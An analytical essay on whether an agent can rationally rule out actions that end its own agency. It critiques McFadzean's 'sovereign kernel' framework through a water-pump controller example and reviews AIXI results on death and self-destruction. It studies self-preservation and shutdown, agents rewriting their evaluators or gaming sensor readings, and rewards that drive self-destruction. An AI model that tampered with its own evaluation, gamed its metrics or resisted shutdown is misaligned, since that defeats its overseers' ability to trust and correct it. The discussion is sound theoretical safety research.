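# Can an agent rationally rule out actions that would end its own agency?

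## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it prefers some results to others but is not certain which will follow. An agent can be a person, a firm or a program that runs a machine. In the usual textbook problem, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and whatever the weather, it survives with its judgement intact. Some actions, however, would destroy the agent or damage its judgement so badly that it could no longer compare one action with another.

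Some writers argue that an agent that understands itself correctly can never coherently choose an action that would end its own agency. They reason that the action would destroy what choosing depends on, so the agent can rule it out before weighing anything. If they are right, accurate self-knowledge is enough to keep an agent from choosing any such action, whatever it wants. That is a strong conclusion to draw from self-knowledge, and whether it holds depends largely on what the terms mean.

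The *evaluator* is whatever part of the agent ranks possible actions or futures. The *self-model* is the part of the agent's world model that represents the agent itself, including how it reasons and how its actions affect it. An *agency-ending action* leaves the agent without a working evaluator, either by destroying the agent or by corrupting its reasoning. *Exclusion* means removing an action from the agent's options altogether. The *exclusion argument* is the argument that a self-model gives an agent grounds to exclude every agency-ending action.

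### The pump controller

A controller runs the pumps that supply a town with water, and it values only the water delivered. Today it can choose among three actions, and it knows what each would do. The figures are totals that include each action's immediate and later effects.

| Action | What the controller does | Water delivered | The controller afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Runs the pumps as usual | 60 units | Running, unchanged |
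| Sacrifice | Puts its own power reserve into the pumps | 100 units | Shut down for good |
| Rewrite | Installs an evaluator that reports 1,000 whatever happens | 5 units | Running, but unable to tell a good future from a bad one |

Sacrifice and Rewrite both end the controller's agency but have little else in common. In Sacrifice, the controller serves its goal and loses everything else, while in Rewrite it serves only the number on the dial. The literature on artificial agents contains a case similar to Rewrite. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau that agents will deliberately alter their own observations to score highly whatever the real state of the environment. In Rewrite, the controller tampers with the evaluator itself rather than with its observations.

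### Four senses of "continuing to exist"

The plainest sense is physical survival, in which the hardware or the body keeps running. Rewrite passes this test because the same processor sits in the same pump house and draws the same current.

Rewrite destroys a working evaluator, which is the capacity to rank futures and act on the ranking. The exclusion argument is about this capacity. An evaluator that returns 1,000 for both a full reservoir and an empty one gives the controller no reason to do anything in particular.

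Staying logically consistent is different from staying an agent, though people easily confuse them because "the action would destroy my reasoning" sounds close to "the action would contradict my reasoning". The evaluator that Rewrite installs is indifferent between all futures, which is perfectly consistent. An agent can also keep functioning with inconsistent beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise for agents who are part of the world they reason about, concludes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no computable way of assigning probabilities can agree with everything that a sufficiently rich mathematical theory implies. A reasoner that runs on a real machine and holds opinions about enough mathematics will therefore have some inconsistency in its beliefs, but it may still run a water supply very well.

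Finally, an agent can keep the same goals. Suppose the controller came to value low electricity bills instead of water delivered. Its hardware would survive and its evaluator would work, but it would rank futures differently. Goals can also outlast the agent that has them. If the town's engineers replaced the spent controller with a new one of the same design, the new controller would also value water delivered, though it might not be the same agent.

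### Three strengths of "rule out"

An agent might rule out an action in the sense of always ranking it last. The evaluator still assigns the action a value, so the agent can still choose it when the alternatives disappear. If Continue broke down and Rewrite became impossible, a controller that ranked Sacrifice last would choose Sacrifice.

Exclusion is stronger because it takes an action off the list of options, so the action's benefit is never weighed, however large. A controller that excludes Sacrifice would refuse it whether the benefit was 100 units or 100 million. The drawback is that when every available action would end the controller's agency, the list is empty and the controller has no instruction.

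The claim that the agent cannot coherently choose the action is stronger still. Coherence means freedom from contradiction in an agent's beliefs and preferences, so anyone who chose Sacrifice or Rewrite with a correct self-model would, on this claim, contradict themselves. An engineer can exclude an action by adding a line of code to a controller that could otherwise have chosen it without contradiction, but adding that line does not make the choice incoherent. The exclusion argument uses the alleged incoherence to justify exclusion. The agent finds that it could not coherently choose the action and takes that as its reason to delete it.

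This puts a heavy burden on the argument's defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the usual normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, which concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together and does not specify which desires are appropriate. By that standard, defenders must show that wanting one's own end involves a contradiction, not just that it is odd, sad or bad policy.

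### Expected utility

The orthodox account of how an agent should weigh its options is expected utility theory. The agent takes each future that an action might lead to, multiplies its value by its probability given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s|a) U(s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* runs over the possible futures, P(s|a) is the probability of *s* if the agent takes *a*, and U(s) is the utility of *s*, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The rational choice is the action with the highest total.

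The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking the umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The recommendation can change even if the order of the utilities stays the same. If being encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2, and being free and dry 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

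The verdict therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility as well as on their order. An agent that ranks its own end as the worst outcome has settled fairly little until it specifies how much worse that outcome is than the others. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no verdict, so zero on this scale is arbitrary and does not stand for "nothing".

U ranks futures, and the definition does not require the agent to be present in them or to have selfish preferences. This also bears on the exclusion argument. The encyclopedia's example is a man who would sacrifice his life rather than let his child die, a preference the theory allows.

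The other feature is P(s|a), whose meaning decision theorists dispute. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey endorsed, defines it as P(a and s) divided by P(a). This ratio measures how likely *s* would be on the news that the agent does *a*. Causal decision theorists, building on a proposal by Leonard Savage, add up the probabilities of the background conditions under which *a* would lead to *s*, and they need no probability for *a* itself. The difference matters once the agent has beliefs about its own behaviour. If it is certain that it will never do *a*, then P(a) is zero and the evidential ratio is undefined.

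### A model of the world with the modeller in it

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what changes when an agent's model of the world includes the agent. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen and presses buttons, and he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging because he is not part of the game world. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and her actions can change her. Much formal work concerns agents like Alexei, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The exclusion argument cannot apply to Alexei because his model does not include him as something an action could damage. The pump controller therefore has to be an agent like Emmy.

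*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives a simple picture of how such an agent uses its world-model. The model includes the agent's own place in the world. To deliberate, the agent makes one copy of the model for each possible action and models itself performing that action in that copy. In the controller's copy for Sacrifice, a simulated controller drains its reserve, making 100 units of water flow, and then stops.

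Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the idea a mathematical form in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent holds beliefs about whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The combined prediction splits into two factors. The first, which they call the self-model, is the probability that the agent will take a given action after a given history. This is a narrower use of the term than the one defined above. The second, the environment model, is the probability of the next observation given that history and action. The agent plans by searching for the best policy using only the environment model.

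There, division by zero does occur. If the self-model gives an action zero probability, the environment model has no defined prediction for what would follow, and the agent cannot compute the action's value. Meulemans and colleagues prevent this with an assumption they call a grain of uncertainty, which is that every possible history keeps some positive probability. The agent can satisfy it by giving some weight to the hypothesis that the universe behaves entirely at random. The failure has nothing to do with death, since it would also occur for a harmless action that the agent was sure it would never take. The claim that an agency-ending action has an "undefined" value is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which failure is meant. If an agent became certain that it would never choose Sacrifice and then could find no value for it, the missing value would be a result of that certainty and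 could not be the reason for it.

A related mistake is to confuse models that predict different things. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that predict observations from actions, models that predict an agent's actions from its observations, and models that predict the joint stream of actions and observations. Their example has a hidden bit and a noisy reading of it. One action resets the bit at random, and the other holds it fixed. A model that predicts observations under any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each further "hold" gives another noisy reading, which changes the probabilities of the bit's values. If a controller always resets the bit after one or two holds, long runs of "hold" never occur, and a finite model can predict the joint stream.

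The finite model is smaller because it omits what never happens. In the same way, a pump controller that never chooses Sacrifice could have a perfect model of its own joint stream with no entry for Sacrifice. The action would be missing even though the controller had not ruled it out for any reason. The exclusion argument therefore requires the agent to have a model that covers actions it does not take.

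The agent does not need a complete self-model. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a self-model accurate in every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent, so it would not fit inside the agent. *World-models containing self-models* treats self-modelling in general as less of a problem and suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that computable agents can learn models of themselves along with the rest of the world. For Sacrifice, a crude self-model is enough, because the agent only has to predict that it will stop computing when it loses power. Rewrite is harder, because the controller has to predict how a different evaluator would behave once installed. A constant output of 1,000 is easy to predict, but a subtler corruption might not be.

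### The argument in numbered steps

With these pieces in place the exclusion argument runs as follows.

1. Choosing requires a working evaluator.
2. The agent's self-model, which is accurate, predicts that action *a* would end the agent's working evaluator.
3. So the agent cannot evaluate the outcome of *a*.
4. An agent cannot rationally choose what it cannot evaluate.
5. So the agent excludes *a*.

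Premise 1 is close to a definition. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* treats the ability to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions as a necessary condition of agency, and few would object. Premise 2 is a factual claim about particular actions, and in the pump example it is assumed to hold for both Sacrifice and Rewrite.

The argument's first problem is the move from premises 1 and 2 to step 3. Premise 1 concerns the moment of choice, when the controller's evaluator is running normally, while premise 2 concerns the time afterwards. A defender must therefore explain why an evaluator that works now cannot assign a value to a future in which it no longer works. The third-party study notes *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel* summarise David McFadzean's version, which explains this with a partial evaluation function, one that assigns values to some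 futures but not others.

Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, lists incommensurable goods, which resist measurement on one scale, among the four major challenges to the orthodox theory. Philosophers have proposed alternative theories in response to such challenges. So an agent may still be able to choose rationally when an option has no utility number, and a defender of premise 4 must have some deeper failure in mind. Even if we grant premise 4, step 5 moves from "cannot rationally choose" to "removes from the options", which is a stronger claim and needs its own justification.

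The argument also rests on two assumptions that its numbered steps do not mention.

6. The agent can judge its own soundness.
7. It is settled which futures contain the same agent.

The word "working" relies on Assumption 6. To apply the argument, the controller must know that its evaluator works now and must recognise when a changed evaluator would not. It cannot find this out by asking the evaluator, because after Rewrite the question "is my evaluator in good order?" would return 1,000, the best mark the controller has ever seen. Careful formal reasoning does not remove the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, examine agents that accept a change to themselves only when they can find a suitable proof about it. An agent with too much power to reason about its successors becomes inconsistent and may approve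 changes that are obviously bad, while one with too little cannot approve changes that are obviously good. The main source of the trouble is Löb's theorem, which says that a sufficiently strong theory proves P whenever it proves "if P is provable, then P".

The phrase "the agent's working evaluator" introduces Assumption 7. Suppose an engineer has installed a backup with the same program and records that starts the instant Sacrifice finishes. An evaluator is then working in the pump house, but theories of identity disagree about whether it is the controller's. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that for an agent like Emmy, her future self is just another part of the environment, and building a successor that shares her goals is not deeply different from making sure her own goals stay the same. Premise 2 fails for Sacrifice if the backup is the same agent, because Sacrifice is then no longer agency-ending,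 but it stands if the backup is a different agent, even though the water, the program and the goal are the same in both cases.

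## The claim that an agent cannot evaluate a future without its own evaluator

David McFadzean gave the most explicit recent defence of step 3 in December 2025, in a series of papers on what he calls Axionic Agency. He self-published the papers in his project's repository, with ChatGPT 5.2 named as co-author, and also explained them in blog posts. An AI system has since posted notes on the papers on a site called *Axionic Agency Research*, whose front page describes the writer as "an AI studying the framework". The notes are useful for the formulas, but they are weaker evidence of what McFadzean means by them than his own writing is.

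*Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* (2025) objects that ordinary decision theory gives every future a value. It argues that if even a catastrophic future has a value, however negative, an agent can trade away its own integrity for a large enough reward. It proposes that if a change would destroy the agent's capacity to evaluate its own future actions, the agent should assign the result no value, rather than a very low one. A companion post, *Alignment as Semantic Constraint* (2025), compares this to division by zero, which yields no number whether or not anyone forbids it.

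### The evaluation function and the kernel

According to *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, the agent's evaluation is a partial function:

E : S × M ⇀ ℝ

S is the set of states the agent can be in, M is the set of changes it could make to itself, and the half-arrow marks the function as partial. E(s, m) is the value, judged from state *s*, of making change *m*, and m(s) is the state that results. A test K returns 1 if that state preserves what McFadzean calls the Sovereign Kernel and 0 if it does not. When K(m(s)) = 0, E(s, m) has no value. The changes that do have one make up the admissible set:

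Adm(s) := { m ∈ M : E(s, m) is defined }

The agent picks the member of Adm(s) with the highest value.

The kernel has three parts. *Reflective control* means that the agent makes no irreversible change to itself without first putting it through its evaluator. *Diachronic authorship* means that the later agent continues the one that made the choice. The notes on *Structural Alignment I*, a paper of 18 December, explain this as the later evaluator descending from the earlier one, so the two need not share hardware. *Semantic fidelity* means that the agent's standards for interpreting its goals survive the change. The agent may drop a goal or replace its whole picture of the world, but it must keep the ability to notice when an interpretation is wrong.

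Rewrite arguably passes the first test, because the pump controller's evaluator assesses the change before the controller installs it. It fails the third, because an evaluator that outputs 1,000 for both a full reservoir and an empty one cannot detect any error. McFadzean's *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025) lists almost exactly this change, fixing utility at a constant output, among those that destroy the kernel, along with deleting the self-model and hard-coding a single policy. It permits moving to new hardware, replacing the planner and discarding old goals.

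*The Sovereign Kernel* (2025), which McFadzean wrote a day before the paper, defines the kernel differently. Its parts are a self that persists over time, the ability to represent alternative futures as one's own possible actions, and the ability to revise how one forms preferences. An agent that permanently locks in its values destroys the kernel under this definition, but it is less clear that it does so under the later one, since the agent might still interpret its frozen values perfectly well. K determines everything the theory excludes, so changing its contents changes which actions the agent can take.

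### The stability theorem

The theorem states that an agent which chooses only among kernel-preserving changes cannot choose a kernel-destroying one. The proof is short:

1. Suppose *m* destroys the kernel, so K(m(s)) = 0.
2. Then E(s, m) is undefined, so *m* is not in Adm(s).
3. The agent picks the highest-valued member of Adm(s), so it does not pick *m*.

Some readers objected that the claim is a tautology. McFadzean agrees in *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint*, but thinks they have missed the point. He compares the theorem to the programming-language slogan that well-typed programs do not go wrong, and says the difficulty lies in the definitions and their enforcement.

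Comparing McFadzean's proof to a proof of type soundness is too generous. A type soundness proof connects two things that a language's designers define separately, a check made before the program runs and the program's behaviour when it runs, so the claim it tries to prove can turn out to be false. McFadzean's proof could not have failed, because it connects a restriction on what the agent chooses with that same restriction. The result depends entirely on the agent having an E with that particular gap, and the theorem gives a rational agent no reason to have one.

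*On Kernel Boundaries* (2025) responds to the related objection that the framework assumes its conclusion. It distinguishes defining a boundary from showing that a system can maintain it under attack. Its example is a gate that rejects any proposal to switch the gate off. Such a gate is reasonable to build and test, but its success in blocking an action is not evidence that the action is incoherent.

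### Shutdown and other endings

McFadzean qualifies the theorem in ways that make it more modest than it sounds. The agent has no duty to keep its body or hardware running. The theorem covers only what the agent can choose by deliberating, so a hardware fault or an intruder can still destroy the kernel, which McFadzean treats as a security failure. On this view, a more capable agent can cause more physical events, but it cannot choose any more kernel-destroying changes than before. Deliberately switching off its own protections does count as a forbidden choice, and a risk threshold determines how dangerous an action must be before the agent rules it out.

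The notes on the first paper cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that implies no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change preserves the kernel. A real agent would therefore need a checker that never approves a change that breaks the kernel but sometimes rejects one that preserves it. Such a checker might reject every change, and the agent would then never modify itself again. McFadzean accepts this and prefers a static agent to one that loses its kernel.

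He also distinguishes three ways in which an agent can stop. *I.2 — Agency as Semantic Constraint* gives the definitions:

- In *succession*, the agent hands control to an authorised successor that preserves the kernel.
- In *surrender*, the agent halts and does not resist intervention, and it does not evaluate its own end as an outcome.
- *Destruction* is physical annihilation without either of the other two, and the agent does not author it.

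If the town's engineers move control to a new machine that keeps the kernel, that is succession. If the controller halts when they press a stop button, that is surrender. If a flood wrecks the pump house, that is destruction. Sacrifice fits none of these categories because it has no successor or stop signal, and the controller does it to itself.

It is hard to establish whether the controller may choose Sacrifice. On 13 December, in *The Sovereign Kernel*, McFadzean listed "no self-termination" among the things his framework ensures. Two days later, in *Alignment as Semantic Constraint*, he called shutdown an event in the agent's control flow and denied that the agent can choose its own destruction. According to the notes on the 18 December paper, however, an agent can coherently choose shutdown or destruction as long as it evaluates the action within a coherent framework, but it cannot destroy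 its evaluator while treating that destruction as a selectable outcome. It is hard to see how both claims can be true, since a controller that shuts down permanently has no working evaluator afterwards.

Perhaps the later paper is meant to exclude only corruption, which rules out Rewrite but allows Sacrifice. That view would be more plausible, but it would give up the original reason for the gap, because the agent would have evaluated a future that contains no evaluator.

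### When the evaluation takes place

The notes on *Structural Alignment I* quote that original reason: once the evaluator has gone, "There is no remaining standpoint from which the comparison is defined." An earlier post, *The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025), gives a longer version of the argument. To consider a change, the agent must represent the self that would result, link its present preferences to that self, compare several futures and apply standards that it could revise. All of this uses the kernel. An agent that considers destroying its kernel is therefore using the kernel to justify the kernel's removal, and McFadzean concludes that the machinery "annihilates itself mid-evaluation".

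An agent can evaluate a future in which its evaluator no longer exists, because the evaluator is still intact while the agent models that future. The evaluator disappears only if the agent goes on to make the change. Similarly, someone who writes a will leaving a house to a niece instead of a cousin compares two futures in which they are dead, but they make the comparison from the standpoint they have while alive.

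The claim rests on confusing the evaluator that exists at the moment of choice, e₀, with whatever evaluator exists afterwards, e₁. Let V(e, f) be the value that evaluator *e* gives to future *f*. To choose, the agent needs V(e₀, f). If the future contains no evaluator, V(e₁, f) is undefined, but the agent doesn't need it. McFadzean's own function E allows for this, because its first argument is the agent's present state, in which the evaluator still works.

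| Action | Value given by the present evaluator | Value given by the evaluator that exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 60 | 60 |
| Sacrifice | 100 | None |
| Rewrite | 5 | 1,000 |

The present evaluator ranks Sacrifice first, Continue second and Rewrite last. It rejects Rewrite because 5 units of water is less than 60, without treating anything as undefined. The controller's model of the world does include the figure of 1,000, but only as the reading a broken device will give, so the evaluator counts it as no water.

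A controller that went by the last column would choose Rewrite, which would be a serious mistake, and McFadzean is right to worry about agents like that. The missing entry doesn't prevent this choice, because it belongs to Sacrifice. Rewrite has a number in that column, and the controller would choose Rewrite because of that number.

Earlier writers on AI safety derived a kind of stability from an agent's ordinary ranking of futures. In *reflective degree of freedom*, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because his present self gives a low rating to the future in which he has taken it. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. His example is an agent that values only paperclips and so tries to build only other paperclip maximisers. This agent can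 evaluate a successor that wants something else, but it assigns that successor a low value.

Both methods reject Rewrite. If McFadzean's function also assigns no value to Sacrifice, the controller can choose only Continue, and the town gets 60 units of water instead of 100. In this example, then, the missing value matters only for Sacrifice, where ending the controller serves its goal.

The methods can also give different answers about Rewrite if we change the figures. Suppose Sacrifice is unavailable and Rewrite would deliver 70 units in total, after counting all the damage the broken evaluator later does. The present evaluator would then choose Rewrite over Continue. McFadzean would regard this as selling the agent's integrity, and perhaps it is, but the controller values only water, and Rewrite delivers 10 more units than Continue. A critic can dislike the goal or doubt the forecast, but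 neither objection shows that the controller has contradicted itself.

### The reply from meaning

McFadzean could make a better argument than the one from the missing standpoint. A number in a ranking has meaning only through the evaluator's interpretation, and a corrupted evaluator may interpret it differently. In *The Axionic Kernel* (2025), he traces most failures of AI alignment to one pattern. Someone specifies a goal in human terms, the agent improves its model of the world, and the agent then reinterprets the goal so that success becomes easier. The notes on *Structural Alignment I* give a matching formula, E(g, M_w, M_s), in which the value depends on a goal description *g*, a model of the world and a model of the self. If the models change, "water delivered" may come to refer to something else, and the rankings from before and after the change could then not be compared.

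This is a good reason to ignore the 1,000, which doesn't measure a quantity of anything, but it doesn't cast doubt on the forecast of 5 units of water delivered. While the controller is deciding about Rewrite, "water delivered" still has its original meaning. The reply does not apply to Sacrifice, because there is no later ranking whose meaning could change.

Gradual corruption is harder to deal with. Suppose the controller measures its success by the water that comes out of household taps. It learns that the flow at the main valve is a good proxy and easier to measure, so it switches to that. Later it switches to the reading on the valve's sensor, and eventually it finds a way to keep the reading high. Each revision may be acceptable by the standard in place when it is made, yet by the end the taps are dry while the controller's recorded performance is higher than ever. The rule of judging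 by the present evaluator works poorly here because each revision changes that evaluator.

So an agent needs some constraint on how it reinterprets its goals, and semantic fidelity is a serious attempt to describe one. *Structural Alignment I* includes a condition that the set of situations that satisfy a goal may not grow unless something in the underlying structure has changed to match. The controller would violate this condition if it started to count a high sensor reading as a success regardless of what came out of the taps. But the condition limits only how an agent may revise its ideas, so an agent could obey it fully and still give Sacrifice a value of 100.

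The gap would not fix gradual corruption by itself either. If the controller's standards have drifted, its test for kernel damage may have drifted too. In the notes on the first paper, the checker is therefore part of the system's trusted core and can receive only restricted upgrades. That protection would help an agent that gave every future a value just as much.

### Other reasons for leaving the value blank

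*Axions as a Type of Agency* (2025) defends the restriction differently. It argues that without the restriction, a system cannot remain an agent once it starts to reflect on itself, and its values become temporary artefacts. Even if that is true, a controller that cares only about water may still think the loss of its agency worth 100 units. The argument is decisive only for an agent that already ranks its own agency above everything else. That ranking is a preference, and the framework was supposed to work whatever the agent prefers.

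The *Axionic Agency FAQ*, part of the AI-written notes, reports a more technical argument from a later paper. If an agent's commitments covered every case, self-reference would allow a commitment whose satisfaction negates itself, so the coverage must be partial. Even if this argument works, it shows only that an agent has no verdict on some self-undermining commitments. "Empty the power reserve into the pumps, then stop" refers to the controller but does not negate itself.

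*Why Axionic Alignment Requires Hybrid Architectures* (2025) points out that a system that scores every possibility can rank an action low but cannot mark it as inadmissible. An engineer who wants a controller that no reward can induce to take certain actions may well leave those actions unscored. This is a practical reason for a design choice, and it would apply equally to actions that no one thinks incoherent.

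If an action's value is undefined, an agent still needs a further instruction to exclude that action. *The Axionic Kernel* treats the undefined value and the pruning of undefined actions as separate steps. Without the pruning step, a controller that encountered an undefined value could stop and ask an engineer, or fall back on some other rule.

### Giving the intact mind a value

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, also begins with an agent whose world model must include the agent itself, but it argues differently for protecting the agent's machinery. The orthogonality thesis is the view that an agent's final goals and its intelligence can vary independently. The post argues that this cannot be fully true of an agent that acts on the physical world.

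The post's agent has three components: a causal model of the universe, a value function that ranks states of the universe, and a search function that uses both to select actions. The model is physically part of the world the search function acts on, so for a powerful search, corrupting the model could be easier than improving the world. The post proposes adding "don't break the world model" to the value function. It counts this as an exception to the thesis because a sufficiently powerful agent must then value at least one thing about itself.

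The post assigns a value where McFadzean assigns none. A footnote makes an exception for an agent that is about to die, since the loss of its world model no longer matters. In the comments, one reader asked whether the agent would still want to build a separate and much more capable optimiser. The post's author eventually replied that an agent which has created a superintelligence sharing its aims, like a dying agent, no longer needs an accurate world model because almost nothing it does afterwards will matter.

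This makes the value of an intact mind depend on how much the mind still has to do. The exception covers Sacrifice because the controller will make no further decisions. In Rewrite, the damaged controller will go on running the pumps, so the exception does not apply.

Other commenters doubted that the agent needs the extra clause. One suggested that it would look after its world model anyway, as a means to whatever else it wants. Another, on the *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* thread, imagined a value function that counts the real paperclips predicted by the agent's current world model. If the agent considered corrupting that model, the still uncorrupted model would predict very few real paperclips, and the agent would reject the plan. The pump table illustrates the same point about timing. The reader who had asked about a separate optimiser concluded that agents which care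 only about results would consume any part of themselves if it looked like a good idea, which is the conclusion McFadzean wants to block.

### An agent that gives its own survival no separate value

If McFadzean were right, no coherent agent could assign values to futures with and without itself on the same scale. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, a preprint from June, defines an agent that does exactly this. Let U be the agent's utility function and G a function that measures how far the agent's final goal is achieved, with both defined over all states of the world. Take any two states *s* and *s′* that are identical except that the agent is operating in one and not in the other. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

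U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

The agent's survival makes exactly as much difference to its utility as it makes to its goal. Such an agent may still prefer to keep running if that serves the goal better, but it places no extra value on survival itself. An agent with U = G + 20 when running and U = G when not running would violate this condition by 20.

The condition contains no contradiction, because setting U equal to G satisfies it, and U is then an ordinary utility function with a value for every state. Rearranging the equation gives U(s) − G(s) = U(s′) − G(s′), so whatever the agent values besides its goal must be the same in both states and cannot depend on whether the agent is operating. The agent could care about low electricity bills as well as water, for example, and still meet the condition.

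The definition alone doesn't imply that the pump controller should choose Sacrifice. Continue and Sacrifice differ both in how much water is delivered and in whether the controller survives, while the condition compares only states that differ in survival alone. We also need to know that the controller values only water, so that U = G. It then assigns 100 to Sacrifice and 60 to Continue, and it would be indifferent between two futures with 100 units each, one with a running controller and one without. McFadzean could object that U can't legitimately assign a value to a future without the controller. To support that objection, he would have to find a contradiction in a function that simply counts water.

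## What value a future without the agent receives

A function that counts water can assign a value to a world without the controller. Many formal agents, however, add up rewards that they receive through their own senses, and they receive none after they stop. So the value such an agent assigns to its own end can depend on a mathematical detail that its designers never intended as a judgment about death.

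### AIXI and its missing probability

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard idealisation of an agent of this kind. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Because its environment is unknown, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and then shifts weight towards the environments that predict its percepts well. It chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. No real computer could run AIXI, but its exact definition lets theorists prove theorems about it.

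Ordinary probabilities for the next percept add up to 1, while AIXI's may add up to less. Some programs in its mixture produce percepts for a while and then nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Suppose that the next reading on a reservoir gauge will be "high" with probability 0.6 and "low" with probability 0.3, and that no other reading is possible. The remaining 0.1 belongs to no reading at all. Mathematicians call a probability function that allows such a shortfall a *semimeasure*, and they call the shortfall the *semimeasure loss*:

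L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action, *e* runs over the possible percepts, and ν(e | h, a) is the probability that the environment ν assigns to each.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed interpreting a semimeasure's loss as the probability that the agent dies. AIXI's policy is a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the function has no input and the agent never acts again. This definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

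This definition of death covers Sacrifice but not Rewrite. After Rewrite, the pump controller still receives readings and acts on them, so no probability is missing, even though its evaluator is useless. The theorems below therefore apply to destruction but not to corrupted reasoning.

### A death state worth zero

Another natural way to model death is as a state the agent can enter but never leave. Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that this model is equivalent to the one with missing probability if the death state always gives a reward of 0. They take an environment with missing probability and build a second one that assigns this probability to an explicit "death percept", which repeats forever with a reward of 0, whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same value in both environments, because an expected value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities. Death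 adds no terms to this sum in the first environment and adds only terms equal to zero in the second.

The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody assigned it that value. This is awkward for McFadzean's claim that such a future has no value at all. After death AIXI has no percepts, no rewards and nothing to evaluate them with, but the policy that leads there still has an ordinary expected value that the agent can compare with those of other policies. His defenders can fairly say that the zero comes from the formula leaving a branch out of a sum, not from any judgement about death.

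Whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on how the other rewards compare with that zero. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately (Theorem 7). If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). They describe the second result as covering rewards between −1 and 0, but the proof works only if every reward is strictly below zero, because a future with only zero rewards would have the same value as death.

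Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step while it is alive, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Survival is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If an engineer subtracts 1 from each reward, the agent receives −0.5 at every step, and survival is worth −5.

| Rewards | Value of surviving | Value of dying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a step alive, 0 a step dead | 5 | 0 | Survive |
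| 1 subtracted from living rewards only | −5 | 0 | Die |
| 1 subtracted from living and dead rewards | −5 | −10 | Survive |

The verdict in the third row is unchanged because every outcome loses the same amount, so survival still scores 5 more than death. The second row differs because the subtraction skips the futures in which the agent is dead. AIXI's formula does this automatically, since the reward for death stays at 0 unless someone adds an explicit death state and sets its reward by hand. An engineer who moves the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore unintentionally changes the agent's preferences.

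Martin and colleagues suggest that giving an agent negative rewards might stop it from improving itself without limit, because it would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a self-destructive agent would itself be dangerous. They also warn that agents people can build may behave differently from the incomputable ones they study.

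Theorem 8 matters for the exclusion argument because the agent in it makes no mistake. It knows its environment, correctly predicts its own end and picks the option with the highest value. That choice is coherent even if its rewards are objectionable.

### What a survivor comes to believe

AIXI doesn't know its environment in advance, and it has difficulty learning that it can die. Suppose the true environment is risky and kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step. A safe environment makes the same predictions rescaled to add up to 1, so the gauge probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. Each time the agent survives a step, the odds of the risky environment against the safe one fall by a factor of 0.9. If the agent starts with even odds and survives 20 steps, the odds are 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, which gives the risky environment a probability of about 11 per cent between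 the two.

Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can learn nothing from that. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds never move back towards the risky environment (Theorem 10). They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually follows, tends to zero however large the real chance is (Theorem 11). The second proof relies on AIXI's particular prior weights, so the result may not hold for other agents that learn from a mixture of hypotheses.

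The agent's beliefs about paths it does not take can be quite different. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." In the paper's example, one action is perfectly safe and another sends the agent off a cliff. AIXI always takes the safe action, and along that path the deadly environment and an otherwise identical safe one would give it exactly the same percepts, so its experience gives it no reason to stop believing that the cliff would kill it.

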